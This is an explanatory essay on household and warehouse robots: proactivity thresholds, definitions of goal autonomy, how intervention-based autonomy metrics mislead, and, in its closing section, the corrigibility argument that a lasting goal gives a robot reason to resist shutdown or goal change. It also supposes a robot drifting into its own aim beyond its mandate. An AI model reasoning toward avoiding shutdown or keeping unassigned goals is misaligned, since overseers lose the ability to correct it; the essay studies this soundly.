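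In the flat, "Bring me the red cup" is a command if the son's contract lets his mother give instructions. If the neighbour's child shouts the same words, the robot should treat them only as evidence of what the child wants. The son's standing arrangement that the robot will look after breakfast authorizes it to act, but isn't a command to act at any particular moment. When the robot decides at ten to eight that it is time to start the coffee, it is acting proactively on a goal the son gave it. If a timer starts the coffee directly, the behaviour is triggered, but if the timer only prompts the software to consider whether to start it, what follows can be proactive.

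Ferreira describes the decision as a threshold test. The system holds a set of commitments, most of them dormant. It assesses how relevant each is to the present situation and calculates a readiness value, λ, for each relevant one. It also sets a single threshold, ϑ, for the whole situation, and a commitment becomes eligible when λ > ϑ. The threshold generally rises when the system is uncertain or when acting would be risky, intrusive or close to the limits of its authority. It falls when delay could cause harm. If several commitments are eligible, the system acts on the one most relevant to the situation, after weighting each by its priority.

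Suppose, with invented numbers, that at ten to eight the robot's readiness is 0.6 for starting breakfast and 0.4 for mentioning that the coffee is running out. With the threshold at 0.5, it starts breakfast and doesn't mention the coffee. If the resident has slept badly and is still in bed, the threshold might rise to 0.7, and the robot would do nothing yet. If the toaster starts to smoke, the threshold might drop to 0.2 while readiness for dealing with a fire hazard jumps to 0.9. Readiness for all three commitments would then exceed the threshold, and the robot would deal with the toaster because its readiness for that is highest.

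When something clears the bar, the robot has to decide what to do, and it may decide to wait. Ferreira treats deliberate waiting as a behaviour in its own right and wants systems to log it. To an observer, deliberate waiting looks the same as inactivity when nothing has cleared the bar. A son who finds no breakfast at half past eight can't tell whether the robot chose to let his mother sleep or never registered that breakfast was due, unless the log records both kinds of inactivity. When the robot does act, it should prefer the smallest intervention that does the job adequately, such as making breakfast without rearranging the cupboards.

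Ferreira offers a theory but no experiments, so it is not yet known how well a robot could make these judgements. Training one would require examples of what mattered, to whom and when, which are expensive to collect and partly subjective. The lower threshold for acting in emergencies is also a weakness, because anyone who can make a situation look urgent can make the robot more likely to act.

### Two definitions of goal autonomy

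A robot can act unprompted on a goal that somebody gave it, so proactivity alone isn't goal autonomy. Goal autonomy has two rival definitions.

On the origin view, a system is autonomous if it generates its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno expressed this view in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995) using Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. They define an object as anything with attributes and possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, a desire or preference that can lead to goals.

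In this framework, even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves the drinker's goal. When it serves no purpose, it is just an object again. The cup gets its goal from the drinker, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore produce their own goals, which they do from motivations. Greed, for example, doesn't specify any state of the world, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

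Luck and d'Inverno use the example of a robot that fits tyres on a production line to show how a machine might count as autonomous. They call its three motivations achievement (getting tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). In normal operation, the robot generates the goal of fitting tyres. When its battery runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging, and when it is in danger of overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing.

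In the later chapter *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast the ability to generate goals with independence from other agents, and link it to Castelfranchi's 1995 notion of goal autonomy. They regard independence as a matter of degree and goal generation as all or nothing. An autonomous agent can depend heavily on others to get things done. It can also adopt their goals, provided it decides to do so for its own ends.

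On Ferreira's authority view, an agent is autonomous if no one holds a mandate over it, wherever its goals came from. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, acceptable risk and limits. The principal creates the mandate by authorizing the agent and can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is "delegated". A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore delegated, however well it drives alone.

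The principal and the owner can be different people. Ferreira defines the owner as whoever the system currently belongs to, who keeps it running and can shut it down. In the breakfast example, the son is the principal, and the rental firm is both owner and operator. If the son revokes his mandate, the robot loses its authority to act for him but may still be switched on. His mandate may also remain formally in force after the firm switches the robot off. An autonomous agent has no principal, so Ferreira assigns responsibility for it to the owner.

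Ferreira asks whether a system is an agent before classifying it as delegated or autonomous, and sets a much higher standard for agency than Luck and d'Inverno do. An agent must have standing goals and be able to perceive, weigh what matters, choose within constraints, and revise its behaviour in light of results. A thermostat fails because it only compares two temperatures. Its setting still counts as a minimal mandate, so the thermostat is a "delegated system" but not a delegated agent.

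The two definitions classify many robots the same way. Under both, a robot that generates its own goals under nobody's authority is autonomous, and a robot that carries out revocable instructions is not. They differ in how they classify a robot that generates its own goals under a mandate, and a robot whose goals came from someone else but can no longer be revoked.

### Four hard cases

**Self-chosen sub-goals.** A robot that has to make breakfast will set itself goals that nobody mentioned, such as finding a clean pan. If this were enough for goal autonomy, every robot that plans would have it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) does, however, treat generating sub-goals as a more advanced form of autonomy than finding a strategy for an assigned task. General heuristics, unlike fixed rules, leave open which goals a robot will set itself, although the final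 task still comes from outside.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing how to pursue externally defined goals, from strong autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and values. The pan-seeking robot has only weak autonomy. It isn't autonomous on the origin view, because its goal of finding a pan derives from another goal it adopted rather than from a motivation. On the authority view, it is a delegated agent because the son's mandate covers breakfast.

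One way to check whether something is still a sub-goal is to cancel the goal it serves. Finding a pan was still a sub-goal if the robot stops looking when the resident says she isn't hungry. If it keeps looking and nothing else requires a pan, the search has become a goal in its own right.

Some researchers build curious robots, which explore without a specific task. Internal signals for novelty, surprise or improving skill lead these robots to discover new goals, such as finding out what a drawer does. Luck and colleagues list curiosity among the motivations that an autonomous agent could have, so these robots are autonomous on their version of the origin view. Van Lier and colleagues place such robots at the highest of their levels for artificial systems, but say that people have assigned them a "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. In their view, setting final goals is a mark of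 human or full autonomy.

Definitions of autonomy differ in how far back they trace a goal. The robot chose to investigate the drawer, but it didn't choose to be curious. Luck and d'Inverno don't require it to, since their tyre-fitting robot didn't choose its motivations either. People don't choose to feel hungry, and few would say that eating is therefore someone else's goal. Yamada's strong autonomy also requires the system to be able to rebuild the standards by which it evaluates its actions, so a robot with a fixed curiosity signal would not qualify.

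On the authority view, the answer depends on who authorized the exploring. If the son told the robot to learn its way around the kitchen, it is a delegated agent. The case is less clear if the maker gave the robot its curiosity. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its developers presumably chose the game and could retrain the program on another. If setting a thermostat creates a mandate, it is hard to see why this control over the program doesn't. Ferreira could reply that the program, unlike the thermostat, doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

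This reply is weaker for a curious home robot whose maker collects what it learns. The maker built in the curiosity, benefits from it, and might be able to remove it with a software update. Whether the maker is a principal would then depend on whether designing the robot counts as authorization, which is a weak basis for deciding whether the robot is autonomous.

Suppose a maker ships a sophisticated robot with the permanent goal of keeping the floor clear, and nobody, including the maker, can change that goal. The robot isn't autonomous on the origin view, because its goal came from the maker, but it is autonomous on the authority view, because nobody retains authority over its pursuit of the goal.

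A resident who wants to leave her walking frame beside the bed has good reason to care that no one can tell this robot to make an exception, even if it seems odd to call the robot autonomous when it didn't choose its purpose. Someone may still be able to switch it off, but unlike withdrawing one goal, that would also stop everything useful the robot does.

Under the origin view, whether the robot is autonomous also depends on a detail of its engineering. If the maker had instead built in tidiness as a motivation, and the robot had generated the goal of a clear floor from it, the robot would count as autonomous, even though the resident might see no difference in its behaviour.

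A woman who lives alone buys a robot and tells it to make breakfast every day. She is its owner, principal and only user. She dies one night, and the robot makes breakfast the next morning. On the origin view, her death changes nothing, because the goal still came from her.

Ferreira doesn't discuss this case, but the definitions allow two outcomes. If the principal's executor takes over the power to revoke the mandate, the robot is still a delegated agent and the executor is its new principal. If the mandate ended when the principal died, or nobody can revoke it, the robot became autonomous without any change to its software.

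The second outcome is less strange than it sounds, because autonomy on this view is a relation between the robot and other people. That relation can change without any change in the robot, just as a woman can become a widow while she is asleep. We therefore can't infer from the new label what the robot can do or will do next. Ownership is a separate matter, so the heirs may be able to switch the robot off before anyone has settled who can give it instructions. An expiry date in the mandate, which Ferreira's design requirements include, would at least stop the robot's authority from continuing indefinitely by default. Naming a successor would also help.

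The two definitions serve different purposes. The origin of a robot's goals matters for predicting its behaviour, because a system that generates goals may produce ones that nobody foresaw. Authority over those goals matters to someone who needs to know who can stop the robot. The clearest approach is to call a goal self-directed if the system generated or adopted it without a person assigning it, and to ask separately whether anyone can revoke it. Sub-goals that lapse with an assigned task don't count as self-directed. Under this approach, the factory robot's goal is irrevocable but not self-directed, while the curious robot's goal of investigating the drawer is self-directed and may be easy to revoke.

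### Three versions of the household robot

The four questions distinguish three versions of the robot that makes breakfast. The on-request robot makes it when the resident asks. The breakfast manager looks after the meal every day because the son gave it that role. The third version started out as a breakfast manager but has also adopted its own aim of keeping the kitchen spotless.

| | On-request robot | Breakfast manager | Robot with its own aim |
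|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal came from | The resident | The son | The robot's own learning |
| How long it lasts | Until breakfast is on the table | Until the role expires or he withdraws it | Indefinitely |
| Whether the robot starts unprompted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether anyone can withdraw the goal | Yes, the resident | Yes, the son | He can forbid it, but the aim may remain |
| Level on the ladder of delegable work | Task or workflow | Role | None for this aim, which nobody delegated |
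| Origin view | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, if the role is an adopted goal | Autonomous, if the aim works as a motivation |
| Authority view | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated, but acting outside its mandate |

The robot that acts only on request may still be very capable and have a great deal of operational autonomy while it works. It might cook for four and recover from a dozen mistakes without help. But its goal ends with the meal, and it doesn't take on another goal until someone asks.

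The breakfast manager is persistent and proactive, but it isn't self-directed, because the son assigned its role and can end it. It is easy to mistake for a self-directed system because it comes into the kitchen unasked, keeps its purpose for months, and sets goals that the son never mentioned, such as ordering coffee on Thursday or starting early on Tuesday. The tyre-fitting robot's built-in drive for achievement keeps producing new goals in much the same way. But the manager's daily goals are means of fulfilling its role, so they should lapse when the role does. If the son decides to make breakfast himself, the manager has no reason left to order coffee.

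An aim like the third robot's could develop gradually. Suppose the son has often corrected the robot for leaving crumbs, and its software has learned to pursue cleanliness for its own sake. It now takes the resident's plate before she has finished and puts the frying pan out of her reach. Nobody assigned this aim, and it no longer helps with breakfast. Van Lier and colleagues exclude from their argument the possibility, "however remote", that robots might choose their own objectives. But this could happen without the robot being rebellious, and Ferreira lists gradual drift through learning among the ways a delegated agent can depart from its mandate.

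On the authority view, this robot is still a delegated agent because the son's mandate remains in force. The robot violates that mandate by hiding the pan, but the son is still its principal. This classification helps establish who should answer for the robot's behaviour, but it is misleading to call an aim "delegated" when nobody delegated it. Revoking the mandate would end the robot's permission to act for the son, but the definition doesn't determine whether this would also remove what the robot had learned, or whether the robot might resist correction. Those are technical questions.

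On an ordinary morning, the breakfast manager and the robot with its own aim could look much alike, since both arrive unasked and wipe the worktop. The difference would show if the resident went into hospital and the son suspended the breakfast role for a fortnight. The manager would have nothing to do, while the other robot might go on wiping the worktop in an empty flat. Before concluding that the robot had its own aim, the son would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a message that never reached it or a cleaning clause in the contract that he had forgotten.

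## Measuring how long a robot works without help

People can count how often they have to help a robot, regardless of who set its goal. An intervention is any event in which a person must act before the system can continue. A robot that needs an intervention every two minutes can't be left alone to make breakfast, but one that needs an intervention once a month probably can. Most published results fall between these rates, and they are hard to compare because companies and researchers count different things.

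### What can be counted

Five measures are in common use or easy to calculate from a log.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | How long attempts took, and what people did between them |
| Tasks per hour | Completed tasks ÷ hours of running | Failures and help, if the robot is fast enough to make up for them |
| Mean time between interventions (MTBI) | Running time ÷ number of interventions | How long each intervention lasted, and how much work got done |
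| Disengagements per mile | Times a person took over from automated driving ÷ miles driven | How hard the miles were, and any help short of taking over |
| Human minutes per robot hour | Minutes people spent on the robot ÷ hours it ran | Whether the time came in one block or in fifty interruptions |

Suppose the breakfast robot runs for 20 hours in a week. It attempts 200 tasks, finishes 180, and needs help 10 times, for 40 minutes in all. Its success rate is 90%, it completes nine tasks an hour, its MTBI is two hours, and it needs two minutes of human time per robot hour. The next week it again runs for 20 hours and needs help only once, when a technician spends five hours refitting its arm. Its MTBI improves to 20 hours, but the human time rises to 15 minutes per robot hour.

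MTBI also favours a robot that attempts very little, since a robot that stays in its dock never needs help. It is most useful when reported alongside tasks per hour. The number of human minutes depends on whether it includes time spent watching the robot. Someone who stands beside the robot for an hour, ready to press the stop button, has spent that hour on it even if she never intervenes.

Disengagements per mile have a similar weakness. A nervous safety driver takes over earlier than a relaxed one would in an identical car, so her car gets a worse score. A company can improve its figure by driving more miles on quiet roads, and remote assistance may not count as a disengagement.

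### An hour of packing boxes

Robotics researchers usually report success per attempt, with a person tidying the scene before each one. *Habilis-β* (February 2026), a study by Tommoro Robotics named after the company's vision-language-action (VLA) model, argues that this misses what happens when a robot repeats a job. Objects end up in slightly different places after each cycle, and small errors build up until someone has to step in. Tommoro therefore ran each model continuously for an hour and recorded both tasks per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI).

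Interventions were either timeouts, when the robot failed to finish a cycle within a set time, or aborts, when the operator stopped the robot, for example with the emergency stop. After either, someone reset the robot and its surroundings, and the run continued.

The physical test used an RB-Y1, a two-armed humanoid from Rainbow Robotics. The robot took one object with each hand from two bins that held more than 100 jumbled items, waited for an open box to pass on a conveyor, and dropped both objects in. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two. Interventions per hour is 3,600 divided by the MTBI in seconds, and interventions per completed task is interventions per hour divided by tasks per hour.

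| Model | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Interventions per hour | Interventions per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 s | About 26 | 0.21 |
| π0.5, ordinary training data | 19 | 46.1 s | About 78 | 4.1 |
| π0.5, Tommoro's training data | 79 | 94.6 s | About 38 | 0.48 |

Habilis-β needed help about once for every five tasks it completed, while π0.5, with ordinary training data, needed help about four times per completed task. Their mean times between interventions (MTBIs) differ by a factor of three, but help per completed task differs by a factor of almost twenty because π0.5 was also much slower.

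More than half of the improvement on both measures came from the data, because π0.5 closed that much of the gap when Tommoro trained it on the same recordings. Tommoro had recorded people steering robots in unstructured play and then repeating the packing job without resets, so the recordings included the awkward positions left by earlier cycles. The remaining difference in reliability may be due to chance, since two models with the same true intervention rate would produce counts as far apart as 26 and 38 in an hour each about one time in six. Habilis-β's lead in tasks per hour is much less likely to be due to chance.

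The protocol also uses "intervention" in an unusual sense. Every cycle ended in either a completed task or an intervention, so an intervention was a failed attempt, even if the robot might have succeeded with ten more seconds. The time limit therefore affects the score. In the simulated version of the test, the limits were 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for a third, an average of 20, so a robot that did nothing would have had an MTBI of 20 seconds. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 model, with ordinary training data, completed about one simulated task an hour and had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds.

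People also helped in ways that the count left out. They shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row. An operator decided when a trial had timed out and clicked a button to reset it, so somebody was watching throughout. If watching counts as help, each model used at least 60 minutes of human time per robot hour.

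Speed and reliability can conflict. Tommoro shortened the uneventful parts of its training demonstrations, such as moving an empty hand across a table. In simulation, this raised Habilis-β from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks per hour but cut its MTBI from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because a robot that attempts more cycles has more chances to fail. Interventions rose from about 50 to 92 an hour but fell from roughly 0.20 to 0.16 per completed task. A warehouse whose only attendant is already busy might prefer the slower version, while one that has attendants to spare and earns money per parcel might prefer the faster version.

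### What current systems have shown

The best results are for single tasks. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's home robot, Memo, folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in rooms it had not seen before. The garments started in baskets, in piles or on the floor, and the company used one version of the model throughout, without collecting data in each home. It set its grading rules beforehand, had a second annotator review every grade, and published the videos. The test excluded socks, bras, underwear and accessories, and some categories were small, such as blouses, where the 94.7% success rate represents 18 of 19 garments.

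Successful folds took 2 minutes 19 seconds on average, so 785 attempts amount to about 30 hours of folding, with a failure roughly every 4.3 hours. This isn't quite an MTBI, because a robot may be able to carry on after folding a blouse badly. The interval is still much longer than 137 seconds, although a robot folding on a bed doesn't have to keep up with a conveyor.

Other companies' results at this level are harder to interpret. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Dyna Robotics' report that Dyna-2 met customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time at sites whose data it had not seen. These criteria are a useful test, but they may vary between customers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes "with no resets and no human intervention". This shows that the robot can do the task, but one run doesn't give a success rate.

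The evidence for whole workflows so far consists of demonstrations by individual companies, such as an hour-long laundry-room workflow by Dyna-2.1. In simulation, a mobile robot with lasting memory has worked through 25 tasks in a row over more than three hours.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no report of a robot holding a standing role in an unstructured setting without human repair. An automated materials laboratory ran for 17 days, but in a structured setting, and other scientists later disputed whether the materials it made were new. A long run also doesn't show that a system can take responsibility for something, as Figure's best-known result illustrates.

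In 2026 Figure livestreamed three of its humanoids taking turns at a conveyor belt. Each robot had to find a package's barcode and put the package down with the barcode underneath. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the company planned an eight-hour shift, extended it to 200 hours, and counted 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds. A battery lasts about four hours, so a fresh robot had to take over around fifty times. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures.

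The robots made mistakes, including dropping packages on the floor. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes an outside expert, Howard, who noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt. She also pointed out that the robots did only one small part of a sorting job. Since the robots mishandled some packages, Adcock's "no failures" more plausibly means that the line kept running.

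The run was long, but the work was among the simpler kinds that can be delegated, because the robots repeated a three-second task a quarter of a million times and didn't have to plan around a deadline or remember what happened the day before. In an earlier ten-hour contest, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924, so the robots were close to human speed at this job. Salvador reported that Figure's robots had a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, which is a better guide to how they handle housework.

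Figure has also run an earlier humanoid in a working car plant. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists more than 1,250 hours of runtime and 90,000 parts loaded during an 11-month deployment. These totals show sustained use, but runtime doesn't measure how often workers stepped in.

### What 50 hours without help proves

Partway through the sorting run, Adcock told Bloomberg that the robots had worked for around 50 hours without intervention, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*. This gives a lower limit on the mean time between interventions (MTBI) but not an exact value, because there were no interventions to divide by.

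Let m be the true MTBI in hours. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−T/m). The shortest MTBI that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

e^(−T/m) = 0.05, so m = T ÷ ln 20 ≈ T ÷ 3.

A robot with an MTBI of about 16.7 hours would get through 50 hours unaided only once in twenty tries, and a less reliable robot would do so even more rarely. A 50-hour run without help is therefore good evidence that the robot's MTBI on that task is at least about 17 hours. The MTBI may be 50 hours or more, but the run doesn't show that.

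By the same calculation, 200 hours without an intervention would support an MTBI of at least 67 hours. If the breakfast robot works for an hour each morning, needing help no more than once a month means an MTBI of at least 30 hours. To show that, its maker would need 90 hours without an intervention, or three months of daily use.

One intervention in 50 hours would lower the limit from 16.7 hours to 10.5, and two summaries on the news aggregator Particle.news describe events that could count as interventions. *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* describes an automatic reset that starts when the model gets stuck, which isn't an intervention if nobody had to act. *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* describes robots that diagnosed their own faults, walked off for maintenance and let another robot take over. If a technician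 had to repair a robot before it could return, that was an intervention for that robot, even though the belt never stopped.

The result therefore describes a work station served by several robots. That may be enough for a warehouse, but a household with one robot would have no replacement to send in, so it would need the figure for a single robot.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Motors wear and grippers loosen, so 50 clean hours on new machines may be a poor guide to how they perform in their sixth month. Companies can also publish only their good runs. A company with a true MTBI of 16.7 hours that made ten 50-hour attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one clean run to advertise. Figure livestreamed its run, which makes a bad result harder to hide, but viewers can't know what happened in earlier tests.

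A calculation of this kind applies only to the task it was made for. The 17 hours apply to turning packages over at that belt, and the same robot might need help the first time it handles an egg.

### How the numbers mislead

Undisclosed teleoperation can inflate any of these figures. Suppose the breakfast robot runs for ten hours and a remote worker steers it for three of them. If the company treats that worker as part of its system, it can report ten hours without an intervention.

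Viewers of robot videos often can't tell whether a person is steering the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how robot makers labelled ten of their own videos in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no label either way. Token Runner couldn't check the tenth. None indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small and promotional, and an unlabelled robot may well have been autonomous.

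When *The Wall Street Journal* tested 1X's NEO robot in 2025, a person operated it from another room in the building. 1X says on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that buyers can schedule a company expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Bernt Børnich of 1X said that everything presented as AI in the launch video was fully autonomous. These statements could all be true, but a buyer would still need to know how many hours a week the expert does the work.

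Figure said that nobody teleoperated its sorting robots, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Some viewers still suspected a hidden operator, but the reporter who wrote TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* found their argument unconvincing. Logs of every remote connection, checked by an outsider, would be better evidence of autonomy than a video.

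Reported results can leave out much of the human work, such as resetting the scene or fixing hardware. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) let general AI models control a real arm. In the first experiment, they fully reset the scene before each trial and then left the arm alone for up to an hour. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but in a kitchen, resetting the scene would be part of the work. In a later experiment, GPT-6 Astra folded a cloth in 55% of trials, taking 31.4 minutes on average. That average covers only successful trials and excludes time spent fixing hardware. If failed trials lasted as long as successful ones, the robot took about 57 minutes per folded cloth.

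Generous time limits have a similar effect. One system's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied the benchmark's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after the limit.

Many simulators pause while a model thinks, giving it unlimited time to respond. The RT-Safe results showed how much this matters for avoiding collisions, and *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on 60 manipulation tasks with deadlines, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a fault warning. The software saves the scene, measures how long the model takes to respond, and runs the scene forward by that amount before the new action takes effect. The best agents built on general vision-language models finished correctly and on time in 19.0% of episodes when thinking time didn't count, and in at most 8.2% when it did.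 People steering the robot remotely succeeded in 96%, so the deadlines were achievable.

The choice of operating domain can affect the measured result more than anything else, so a company could truthfully advertise a success rate that is much lower elsewhere. Sunday gave versions of its model different amounts of general training, then the same training on folding. The version with no general training folded garments successfully 96% of the time in the environments where it had learned to fold, and 14% of the time in other environments.

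Even with the same robot on the same morning, the count depends on what qualifies as an intervention. Suppose that during an hour of breakfast the following things happen:

- The robot's software freezes and restarts itself.
- A remote worker approves its use of the hob.
- A teleoperator opens a stiff drawer for it.
- The resident picks up a spoon it dropped.
- The son changes its flat battery.

The approval, the drawer and the battery each required a person to act before the robot could continue, so there were three interventions and the MTBI is 20 minutes. A company that counted only physical contact needed to keep the robot going would include only the battery and report an MTBI of one hour. A company that counted only emergency stops would report no interventions. None of these counts includes the spoon, because the robot could have continued without it, even though an 80-year-old had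 to bend down and pick it up.

Figure used a stricter rule in its home trials. If a person had to step in for safety, the company ended the trial and scored it as a failure. These interventions therefore lower the success rate, so comparing that rate with another company's MTBI would be a mistake.

### Whether time horizons work for robots

Researchers who study software agents have a popular way to summarize how long a task an agent can handle. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

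P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. By 2026 the best measured horizons exceeded ten hours. On METR's revised set of tasks, they have doubled about every four months since 2023. Horizons at 80% success are several times shorter.

A time horizon measures the length of one task. Figure's robots do not have a horizon of 200 hours, because sorting each package was a separate task of about three seconds. A ten-hour programming job requires an agent to keep track of earlier decisions and notice when they conflict, whereas the robots needed no memory of a package once they had put it down. MTBI is the right measure for repeated work like package sorting.

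Applying the curve to robots also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for robots, which is often false in manipulation. In the trials by Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, Astra stacked cups in eight of ten attempts but closed a lid in only two, although people do either in moments. Closing a lid is difficult because it requires precise contact, which has little to do with how long the task takes. If success doesn't fall steadily as tasks take people longer, h depends mostly on which tasks the testers chose.

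The length of a task can also be measured by the time a person needs or the time the robot needs, and these can differ greatly. In a test that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, general AI agents controlling a real arm spent about 30 minutes on tasks that a person completes in 20 seconds, so the robot had to avoid accidents for half an hour. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends measuring the size of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reporting the robot's own time and any human help separately.

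With those additions, a time horizon could be useful within one family of jobs, such as kitchen work in a stated range of homes, if testers first checked that longer jobs were harder. A single figure for all physical work would mean little. The data for long jobs also don't exist yet. None of the benchmarks that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reviewed tests a workflow with shared resources and deadlines, or a role that lasts for days.

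### An independent robot can be unsafe

None of these measures shows how often a machine hurts someone. Self-driving taxis provide the best data on that. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

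This is the company's own analysis, and it depends on a fair choice of comparison drivers. Even if it is accurate, it measures safety rather than independence. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff, and the crash rate does not reflect whether they do so once in ten miles or once in ten thousand. A fleet with a poor MTBI can be very safe if its cars stop and request help at the right moments.

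Working without help can also make a robot less safe. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The cars would have been safer if they had asked someone first. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incident adds nothing to the crash count. It wouldn't necessarily add to a count of interventions either, since a car can drive into a closed road without anyone's help.

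A home robot's maker could likewise raise the MTBI by programming the robot to stop asking before it uses the hob. Most of the time nothing would go wrong, so the published figure would improve even if the change made a fire more likely. Injuries are also much rarer than interventions, so 50 hours without an intervention is far too little to estimate the injury rate.

### What an autonomy claim should disclose

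*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a "harness card" that records the conditions of a robot test, including the definition and rate of interventions. Sunday wants every result to state its scope and the work needed to adapt the robot to each new site. Combining their proposals with the problems above gives a list that a buyer or regulator could ask a company to complete:

- The job, the places and objects it covered, and what the company excluded.
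- The software version, and any data collection, training or preparation for that particular site.
- How many robots took part, how long each ran and how many attempts it made, including test runs that the company stopped early or did not publish.
- What counted as an intervention, how many there were, and whether the rule was fixed before the test.
- Every minute of teleoperation, and every remote approval or piece of advice.
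- All human time per robot hour, with watching, resetting, refilling, charging and repairs listed separately.
- Automatic resets and replacements of one robot by another.
- For simulations, whether the world kept moving while the model was thinking.
- Tasks completed per hour, time limits, and how long a skilled person would take over the same work.
- Who judged success, and whether they looked at the physical result or relied on the robot's own report.
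- Injuries, damage and near misses, reported separately from all of the above.

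## Whether a persistent goal makes a robot harder to correct

Counting interventions shows how often a robot needs a person, but not how it responds when a person wants to interrupt it while it is working without trouble. For example, the son may want the breakfast robot to stop tidying, or the rental firm may want to switch it off and change its software. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections despite having incentives to resist them. Some researchers argue that a lasting goal creates those incentives.

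### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Continuing to operate usually helps a robot achieve a lasting goal.
2. A sufficiently capable planner will work this out.
3. A body gives the robot physical means to act on it.
4. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid interruption.

A robot has a reason to avoid being stopped if plans in which it keeps running score higher against its goal than plans in which someone stops it. The robot doesn't have to be conscious or afraid.

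Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, even if its designers gave survival no value, because it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. He thought the word "drive" misleading because an agent can seek survival as a means to its goal without feeling an urge to survive, just as people file tax returns to avoid trouble.

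Soares and colleagues applied this reasoning to an agent with a shutdown button, and concluded that almost any goal gives the agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The agent has the same incentive to prevent changes to its goal. If the rental firm replaces the robot's goal, the robot will stop pursuing the old one, which is a loss by the old goal's standard.

### What a longer goal changes

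Even a short errand can give a robot a reason to avoid interruption. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and fetching coffee takes only a few minutes. A persistent goal strengthens this reason because switching the robot off leaves more of the goal unfinished. Suppose the robot's goal is to serve as many breakfasts as possible, and there is a 10% chance that the son will switch it off permanently tomorrow. If the robot has one breakfast left to serve, preventing the shutdown saves 0.1 breakfasts on average. If it has 300 left, preventing the shutdown saves 30. If blocking the switch meant serving one fewer breakfast, only the robot with 300 left would gain by it.

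This calculation assumes that breakfasts nobody wants any more still count towards the goal. If the goal is to make breakfast for as long as the son wants it, breakfasts made after he cancels the role don't count, so the robot gains nothing by stopping him from switching it off. It might still gain by talking him out of cancelling. Whether the robot keeps the goal after a person withdraws it therefore matters more than how long the goal runs, so the robot with its own aim of a spotless kitchen is more worrying than the breakfast manager.

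A lasting goal may not depend on one machine. Bostrom points out that software agents that can switch bodies or copy themselves may have little reason to preserve a particular body. If a robot's goal is that a resident gets her breakfast, and the rental firm sends another robot to make it, switching off the first robot doesn't hinder the goal. That robot would have more reason to resist a change of goal across the whole fleet.

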